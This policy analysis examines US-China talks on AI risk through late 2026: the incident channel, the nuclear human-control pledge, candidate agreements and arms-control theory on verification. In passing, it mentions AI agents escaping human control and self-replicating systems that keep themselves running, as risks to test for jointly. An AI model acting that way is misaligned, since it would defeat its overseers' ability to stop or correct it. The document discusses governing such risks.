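# What the United States and China Could Agree on Next About AI

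## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems are American or Chinese. The two governments have talked about the dangers of those systems since 2023, with long gaps, and by early December 2026 they had agreed on three things, none of which limits what either country may build. In 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel through which each can warn the other of a serious AI incident.

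Officials and outside experts have proposed much more, from joint work against AI-enabled biological weapons to shared limits on what AI systems may do. How far each proposal would go beyond the existing agreements depends on what those agreements contain and how firm they are.

### The first attempts, 2023 and 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping began discussing AI in November 2023 in Woodside, California. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious there about a hotline between the capitals for AI emergencies, according to a Los Angeles Times account of the early talks published just before the May 2026 summit. The two presidents authorised follow-up talks for the next year.

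Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation came with high hopes, but that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls, the US rules that keep the most advanced chips out of China. The evidence for this account is thin, because the only participant the newspaper names is American and its sources were looking back two years.

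American officials of the time disagree about why the Chinese side behaved as it did. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two reasons. He said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". They were also less convinced than Americans that companies would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. They therefore saw little connection between the AI that China was putting into its factories and loss of control, where an AI system acts against the will of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it.

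Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was ever so uninterested in loss of control. He said Chinese developers follow American work closely, and some have complained openly about how little computing power they have. If Sullivan is right, Chinese interest in loss of control should grow as Chinese systems improve. Remler's view suggests that some of the indifference in Geneva was a negotiating posture, and that Beijing may want something in return for dropping it, most obviously chips.

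Biden and Xi nonetheless agreed on the nuclear pledge in Lima that November. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

### Why the talks resumed in 2026

The change came in the spring of 2026, when the American company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. People in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before President Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. A senior administration official said the form of such a channel had not been decided.

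Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the same newspaper that almost no US policymakers wanted formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that one side would win outright.

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails at their May summit but produced no text on AI (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). They did agree on a Board of Trade to manage commerce between the two countries (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026), and AI returned to the agenda through trade talks.

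Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead on trade for their governments, met in the United States on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue there under what it calls the economic and trade consultation mechanism, and also announced tariff cuts and plans for trade and investment councils (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The dialogue was the first only under that mechanism, since the two governments had held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time, a contrast Roytburg (2026) drew in the headline *The U.S. and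 China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

Putting AI under the trade talks places it among matters that both leaders follow closely, but also next to the chip dispute that dominated the 2024 Geneva meeting. In the week of the November summit in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened controls again, this time on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, through a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report published by Mint. Bessent leads the AI talks for the United States while his department drafts the restrictions that China most resents. That could make a trade-off easier to strike, or it could equally let chips crowd out everything else, as in Geneva.

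### The texts of 25–26 September

Late on Friday 25 September, the day Xi's state visit ended, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, published *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) the next day. The American wording below comes from quotations in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua and from the foreign ministry statement in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

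| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese texts kept "AI". The word itself matters little, but the discrepancy shows that one government can announce an agreement while the other carries on as before.

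The dates differ too, since "by November" allowed for an earlier meeting and "in November" did not. The Taiwanese news site UDN gave a third version in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reporting that the two sides had settled on the fourth quarter, which runs to the end of December.

Washington and Beijing describe the incident channel in almost identical terms, and neither gives much detail. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

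### Readouts, commitments and treaties

The September documents are readouts, meaning each is one government's own account of a meeting. The other government does not sign it and may publish something different. If both governments report the same point, that is good evidence that the leaders agreed on it, but a point that only one reports rests on that government's word.

A political commitment goes further. Governments make a public promise, usually in jointly agreed words. The promise has no legal force, but a government that breaks it damages its reputation. The Lima pledge was one such commitment. So was the declaration that Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued together in Shenzhen in November, reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes that line and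 also reports a weaker kind of evidence, Bessent's remark on television that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Chinese readout of their meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's wish that AI "always remains under human control" but does not mention military decisions.

The United States and China have no treaty on AI, meaning no written agreement on it that binds them under international law. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that one was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave the president room to approve talks. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. In China, the standing committee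 of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. Arms control treaties, which limit the possession, development or use of a weapon or military capability, often include ways for each party to check that the other is complying.

The dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, more modest steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may own. They require little of either government, which helps explain why they came first.

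In official talks, or Track I, governments negotiate and can make commitments. Unofficial talks, or Track II, bring together scholars, former officials and company staff, who can try out ideas but cannot make promises for a government. The AI dialogue is Track I. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described it on 28 September as a dialogue between governments and added that the United Nations should keep the central role in governing AI worldwide.

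Some meetings fall between the two. On 12 November, a "China-US Political Dialogue" in Beijing brought together Chinese government bodies, think tanks and universities with people from American political parties and business. UA.News' *China and US hold political dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026) reports calls for more contact but no commitments. The meeting was not about AI.

### From Bessent's speech to the Miami summit

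Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. In prepared remarks quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also warned against overestimating how far the two countries' interests coincide.

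Bessent said both sides "had agreed" on the alert channel, and the September texts support this. He expected an exchange on testing, but neither September text includes it. It is an American proposal that Beijing had not publicly taken up. A related idea has appeared in the Chinese press. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, proposes that the dialogue next take up the question of what developers must do before they release a system.

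Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese readout mentions neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel, but it records an agreement to draw up an "action plan" for the overall relationship, which might eventually include AI. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what these would contain. According to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), the trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

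UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and that their teams had held several rounds of preparation, in person and online, on the agenda and participants. No other outlet seems to have reported the date. On 24 November Caixin still described the meeting as due that month.

No public record has emerged that the round took place, nor any readout, list of participants, decisions or date for the next round. This may mean it did not happen, because the same trade officials usually announce their meetings. Their new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry publicised it the next day, as A News reported. The ministry had also announced the first AI dialogue within days of holding it. Still, officials may have met without publicity, or the two sides may have postponed the round until their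 leaders next meet. The 27th was the day after Thanksgiving, an awkward date for an American delegation.

Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies, which Trump hosts near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The last detailed report before the summit, Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20*, anticipates a one-to-one meeting between them, their fourth since May, but does not mention AI. Xi's attendance has been public since mid-November, when Varela (2026), in *Xi Jinping asistirá en diciembre a la Cumbre del G20 en Miami*, reported that the two foreign ministers had discussed the visit by telephone.

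Neither government has announced an AI item for Miami. Any result on AI is more likely to come from the two presidents' meeting than from the G20 summit. Washington had already cut back the summit's agenda by July, according to sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026).

### The candidates for a next agreement

Before Shenzhen, The Straits Times listed the AI risks that worry both governments or could divide them: hacking of infrastructure, help with building bioweapons, AI agents that slip out of control, military use and mass surveillance. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps.) Most of the serious proposals fall under six subjects, ordered here roughly by how close they are to the existing texts, with the closest first.

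- Incident notification. The two governments have agreed on a channel and on nothing about its use. A further agreement would have to define an incident, name the office at each end and settle what a warning must contain.
- Shared assessment of loss-of-control risk. The September texts cover "risks" in general. Bessent's exchange of testing practices would be a beginning, and a joint assessment would go beyond it by having experts from both countries look for the same dangerous behaviour, for instance an AI system copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running without human help.
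- Human control over military decisions. The Lima pledge covers nuclear weapons only. A wider pledge would reach conventional forces, and it would put into a shared text what so far rests on Bessent's television interview.
- AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the systems such as power, water and hospitals whose failure would endanger the public. Neither September text mentions them. A limit here would be the first AI agreement between the two about what their own hackers may do to each other.
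- AI-enabled biological weapons. These too are missing from the September texts. Here the main worry is a third party, a terrorist group or a lone individual to whom an AI system gives knowledge they would otherwise lack, so an agreement would mostly add duties for developers and an exchange of warnings.
- Joint red lines: behaviours, uses or capabilities that both governments agree must never occur, or that developers must not reach without stated safeguards. Trump's "joint guardrails" may point this way. Red lines of the second sort would be the first limits on AI development itself, and neither government could rely on them without some way of checking laboratories in the other country.

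## What makes a subject suitable for an agreement between rivals?

The six candidates would ask very different things of Washington and Beijing. An incident channel mostly needs someone to pick up at the other end, whereas red lines on AI development would need each government to hold back without being sure that the other was doing the same. Scholars of arms control have long studied when rivals can keep promises of that kind. Their work, with an addition for a technology that private companies build, gives five tests for judging the candidates:

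- Both governments fear the same harm.
- Restraint costs neither of them much advantage over the other.
- Each can see when the other breaks the agreement.
- Checking does not expose secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.
- Each can make its own companies, armed forces and intelligence services comply.

Few subjects pass all five tests, and not every agreement has to. The more the two governments give up, the more each needs to see what the other is doing.

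### Why a rival might keep its word

A simple game shows how far self-interest alone can hold an agreement together. Suppose the two governments promise not to use AI to break into each other's power grids, and each decides every three months whether to keep the promise. If both keep it, each scores 3 for that period. If only one cheats, it scores 5 and the other scores less than 1. If both cheat, each scores 1.

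If two rivals played a prisoner's dilemma only once, both would cheat, because each scores more by cheating whatever the other does. Repeating the game changes this, because each can threaten to stop cooperating for good if it discovers that the other has cheated.

The force of that threat depends on how much a government cares about the future. Call the weight it gives to the next period δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.8, a point in the next period is worth 0.8 of a point today, and a point in the period after that is worth 0.64. Keeping the promise for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which comes to 15 points. A government that cheats and escapes discovery for n periods scores 5 in each of them and 1 in every period afterwards. Comparing the two totals gives the condition for restraint to hold:

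δⁿ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

| Periods before discovery (n) | δ needed for restraint to hold | Total from cheating when δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16.8 |

At δ = 0.8, a government keeps the agreement if it expects the other to catch it cheating within nine months, and breaks it if it expects to cheat undetected for a year.

The payoffs matter as much as the speed of discovery. Raising the prize for cheating from 5 to 9, as might happen if a secret lead in AI could decide a war, raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. If mutual cheating is a disaster in which each side loses 3 points instead of gaining 1, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If only one government expects the disaster, the other's threshold stays at 0.5, and the agreement depends on the less worried side. The two governments were roughly in this position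 in Geneva in 2024, if Jake Sullivan is right that Chinese officials saw little connection between their own AI and loss of control.

The value of δ, the weight each side gives to future periods, is uncertain. Aalok Mehta described US policymakers who see AI as a race that one side will win outright, and they have little reason to care about the periods after the race ends.

### What the game leaves out

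In the game, neither government wrongly accuses the other. If each period instead carries a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm that ends cooperation for good, the value of keeping the promise at δ = 0.8 drops from 15 to 13.3. Cheating for three periods before discovery, which used to be the worse choice, is now the better one, worth about 14.4. A modest rate of false alarms can therefore undo an agreement that both sides would otherwise have kept, which is a serious problem for any deal that depends on identifying who was behind a cyberattack.

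The game also gives both players the same scores, but real limits hurt one side more than the other, and governments know it. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018), states have negotiated over weapons to disarm, to make war less likely and to gain an advantage, often with several of these aims at once. During the Cold War the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union was ahead. That history makes it easier to understand why Chinese officials might see "a trap" in American proposals, as Sullivan has complained.

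A player in the game also cannot do anything permanent. Once the other side discovers the breach, both go back to scoring 1 and the game continues. But a company that publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot take it back, and nobody can recall an engineered virus. Where one breach could do lasting damage, ending cooperation in response comes too late, so an agreement has to prevent the breach.

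Finally, the game assumes that a country will respond once it discovers a breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, disputes this. It argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The claim is sweeping and comes from a committed critic of arms control, but the point about timing is sound. In the formula, n should count the periods until the other side acts on a breach, which can be many more than the periods until an intelligence analyst notices it.

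### When inspection gives too much away

Because discovering violations quickly is so valuable, rivals have an obvious reason to allow inspections. But in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) asks how adversaries can prove that they are complying without making themselves more vulnerable to espionage.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a theory on that problem. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should prefer a deal that produces the same balance of power without the expense. Coe and Vaynman argue that the fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain why such deals are rare, because a state that means to comply can always prove it by allowing inspections. They ask why states so seldom do.

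In their model, one state can secretly try to build a new weapon. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ (lambda). If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ (tau). Without any inspections, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the two states' combined savings from the deal, and G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if the other side had caught and punished it. The left-hand side is the most the rival can offer for compliance, multiplied by τ, the chance that cheating is detected. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Good spying raises τ and makes a deal easier, while a weapon that is quick to build or would transform the balance of power makes one harder.

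When spying is too weak to detect cheating reliably, the suspected state can make cheating easier to detect by admitting inspectors. If inspectors learned only whether the state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But an inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If reassuring one side takes more openness than the other can safely allow, no agreement exists that both would keep.

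They find this trade-off in Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had by then suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for both concealing weapons work and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow him and had placed spies among earlier inspectors, so giving inspectors full access could have led to his death. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

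The more common reading of the case is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had such weapons. Coe and Vaynman draw on a study by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for that reading and a good deal against it.

Careful design can reduce the trade-off. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators dropped a plan for "anytime anywhere" inspections and settled for measures that included a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman also expect deals to be easier where both sides trust a third party to inspect, where technology lets each side watch the other from outside, and where both societies are open.

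The United States and China are not well placed on any of these counts. China is a closed society. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what it is computing. Third-party inspectors would need access to some of the most valuable commercial secrets in both countries, and each government would worry that the other had recruited them. Coe and Vaynman's model excludes false alarms, but they note that a high rate would make any deal harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still be punished.

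### Telling a weapon from a product

How bad the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) focuses on two properties. One is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, judging by how the technology looks, how it is made, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widespread.

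Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapon technologies over 29 historical episodes. Long-range rockets since 1970 have few uses, and military ones are easy to tell from civilian ones. The superpowers managed to limit them. Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states have been able to accept intrusive inspections. Ships and aircraft are everywhere, but the military ones are easy to recognize, and states have limited them while relying on their own intelligence or on restricted visits. Vaynman and Volpe call the remaining category, technologies that are both widespread and hard to tell apart, a "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, recent drones and modern biology. Only biology has a treaty, and that treaty gives the parties no agreed way to check each other's compliance.

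The two scholars judged that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they judged both the technology and the outcome, and because many other things affect whether states sign. Still, the theory's implication for AI should be taken seriously, because AI does badly on nearly all of their criteria. It is not among the 24 technologies they studied, since they counted only weapons and the vehicles or systems that carry them. The same model can help a programmer repair a hospital's software or attack it, the user can switch between the two within minutes, and no physical trace in the outside world shows which is happening.

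How easily states can tell military technology from civilian technology can change. In the early 1960s Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and an attempt to freeze missile numbers failed over inspections. A decade later the missiles sat in silos, the space rockets were much larger, and the United States no longer needed inspections to tell them apart. Even where the two stay hard to distinguish, Vaynman and Volpe expect states to do best with narrow limits on activities they can monitor. For AI, that favours a promise on a specific issue, such as who decides to launch a nuclear weapon, over general limits on the technology.

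Both theories were also developed for limits on weapons. Confidence-building measures, such as exchanging warnings or testing methods, give rivals less reason to cheat and need less checking than such limits do, so they can work even for a technology in the dead zone.

### Who has to obey

Coe and Vaynman's model treats each state as a single player, which their own historical account shows is a considerable simplification. The Soviet leadership accepted missile inspections in the 1980s only after deciding that its generals were resisting them mainly to hide waste and incompetence. With AI, governments have to win the support of companies as well as generals.

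*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that the two governments oversaw AI companies in quite different ways in 2024. China required providers of certain AI services that could mobilise the public to file their algorithms and security assessments with its internet regulator. In the United States, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the Trump administration has since rescinded it. Many other American commitments were voluntary.

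China therefore had the firmer legal hold over its companies, but that hold applied to public-facing services and was largely meant to control content. Neither country's arrangement would have covered an intelligence agency that used a model in secret. For military and intelligence uses, compliance depends on orders from senior leaders, which the other side has to take largely on trust.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

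In that study, Siddiqui and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which AI risks and remedies the two countries already see alike. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, policy papers and reports by AI companies, and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

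That choice makes the study a better guide to what both countries fear than joint statements are. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warns of deliberate misuse of AI and of problems in controlling it. Unofficial dialogues have gone further. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" from a dialogue between American and Chinese participants. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and statements from unofficial dialogues don't commit any government.

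The researchers sorted 430 passages by the risk or remedy they addressed, then graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. It was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users who know too little about the AI they use. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, including self-replication and help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and on testing models before release.

American and Chinese documents sometimes used similar words for different concerns. On chemical and biological weapons, American documents asked how much an AI system adds to what a person could already find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals under the heading of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft but removed the reference from a later one. There was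 some Chinese concern about AI systems that copy themselves or escape human control, but far more American discussion.

Overlap was weak on risk assessments and on disclosing information to outsiders. That is a bad sign for any agreement that needs checking, since these are among the tools that would let each country see whether the other was complying.

Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how consistently different readers would code the same passage, although two of them graded the overlap separately and then settled their differences. The American side of their comparison relies heavily on Biden's order, and the evidence predates the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview by two years. They also point out that common ground does not show where talks would do the most good. Agreement that chatbots should be reliable, for example, is welcome but does little to make either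 country safer from the other.

### What rivals can safely work on together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the risks of rivals working together on a danger they both recognize. For four areas of research, it assesses how much cooperation would advance AI generally, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give someone the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

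| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Testing of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

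Protocols are the most suitable subject because they record what both sides already know. Verification research is nearly as suitable because it aims to confirm claims about a system, not to improve it. Testing is more delicate because finding the worst a model can do involves techniques that draw out its best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to get more out of its own models. Testing for biological or cyber dangers also requires specialist knowledge that governments guard closely.

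The grades are the judgements of 22 researchers, none of whom lists a Chinese institution. Siddiqui is a lead author of both studies, so they are not fully independent. Bucknall and colleagues also weighed only the risks of cooperating and left the benefits for later work. Even so, the grades help in assessing Scott Bessent's November proposal to exchange best practices in testing. Writing down how each country tests its models would fall in the safest row of the table. Testing each other's models for help with bioweapons would be much harder, although both governments have reason to fear that danger.

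Some cooperation needs no agreement. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of its Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. It did so because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. An AI developer could share a safety technique for the same reasons. But some of these techniques also make models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer.

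## How could the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons be extended?

The pledge that Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024 is one sentence long. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and added that their countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Jake Sullivan told reporters that the United States and China had never made such a statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Chinese government's summary of the meeting made the same point, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

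The pledge was easy for the two rivals to agree on because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and neither had to give up a weapon or a research programme. They had so little to gain from cheating that they could do without inspections.

The sentence is also narrow, covering only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons and nothing before or after it. Chinese scholars tend to paraphrase it more broadly. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University describes the principle as "ensuring that nuclear weapons are always under human control", which might also cover how crews guard, move and ready the weapons. Neither version defines human control.

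### Where AI can enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of people, sensors, computers and radio links that a government uses to learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. Governments could use AI at each of five steps in this process.

| Step | What AI could do | Does the Lima pledge apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Search satellite, radar and sonar data for launchers, submarines and missiles in flight | No |
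| Warning | Judge whether the signals amount to an attack | No |
| Options | Propose targets and responses, and predict the enemy's reaction | No |
| Authorisation | Decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Transmission | Route an order to launch crews and check that it is genuine | Only if the system could create or alter an order |

Most of the danger lies in the steps before authorisation. Some of the worst false alarms of the Cold War ended harmlessly because human judgment prevailed, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in an April 2022 article (CNAS 2022). In September 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

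A hypothetical example shows why this judgment is hard to hand over to software. Suppose that warning software detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm is real only about 1 per cent of the time. If a crisis has raised that chance to one in 100, the same alarm is real about 91 per cent of the time. The difference comes entirely from the estimated chance of an attack, which is a political judgment. If the software shows a president a single confidence figure, that figure already depends on such an estimate, and the president may not know how it was made.

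Both governments could automate sensing, warning and the drafting of options without breaking the Lima pledge, because a leader who followed the software's advice would still have made the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the American broadcaster VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. Qi Haotian writes in the Tsinghua collection that AI's role in nuclear forces is more than "controlling the button", because engineers embed it at many points in large systems of people and machines.

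The Lima wording does not settle whether orders given in advance would count as human control. A leader might direct in peacetime that missiles should launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions at home and contact with the capital is lost. A person would have made that decision, but perhaps years before the war began. The Soviet Union came close to this in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, although most accounts describe a small crew of officers who still had to act before anything launched.

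### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Two years after Lima, Scott Bessent described a much wider promise. On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". All three quotations are from The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

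These are three different promises. Taken literally, the first would ban shipboard defences against incoming missiles that, according to CNAS, needed no human decision to fire in 2022. The second would allow such defences but prevent machines from acting alone in anything "major". The third covers only the start of an operation, so machines could choose every target once a general had ordered it.

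The evidence that Xi agreed to any of the three is weak. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the pledge. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that The Epoch Times asked the White House about it and had no reply by publication. Xinhua's readout has only Xi's general wish that AI stay under human control. Beijing had used almost the same wording before the supposed agreement on military decisions. Its readout of the September summit said "AI must be kept under human control", as quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* In 2024, by contrast, Beijing's summary repeated the specific promise on nuclear weapons.

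Bessent may have accurately reported a private exchange that Beijing chose not to publish, or he may have mistaken a general remark about human control for a commitment on military operations. Either way, the United States could not hold China to it. Udinmwen (2026) noted at the end of November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

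### The three-power declaration

The two governments showed on the same day that they could agree on a text. Their declaration with Vladimir Putin has four short points, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). Besides the line on nuclear war, the last point commits the three countries to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI. The versions published by the three governments differ mainly in the order of the names, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026).

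The declaration commits the three countries to little. The leaders gave no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China still rejects three-way talks on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller, although the Pentagon expects China's arsenal to reach 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade.

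A nuclear dialogue could nevertheless be useful for AI, because it should bring in officials who understand nuclear command, whereas trade officials lead the AI dialogue. But earlier nuclear consultations between the two countries, held in November 2023, reportedly made little progress, and China later suspended them over US arms sales to Taiwan, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

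### A joint written text

The first possible extension is to write down what Bessent said. A modest version would repeat the Lima sentence with Trump in Biden's place and add a second sentence on non-nuclear forces. The main benefit would be that each country's armed forces would have the same words from their own leader, and a later president could cite them. Before the Shenzhen summit, Jacob Stokes, also of the Center for a New American Security, similarly proposed that Trump and Xi tell their governments to work out how to implement and verify the nuclear pledge (Stokes 2025).

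The obstacle is that both militaries want to automate more of warfare. Liao said that the People's Liberation Army, China's military, hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Chinese scholars also advise patience. Sun recommends "deepening existing principled consensus" on military matters and advises against rushing into substantive military talks, which suggests that Beijing would agree to a general sentence more easily than a specific one.

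Nobody could check compliance from outside. Anyone could see whether the two texts matched, and after Shenzhen even that would be progress.

### Definitions of human control and of a "major" operation

A joint sentence would achieve little if each side read it differently. Scholars have worked on that problem for years in a US–China Track II dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The dialogue began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

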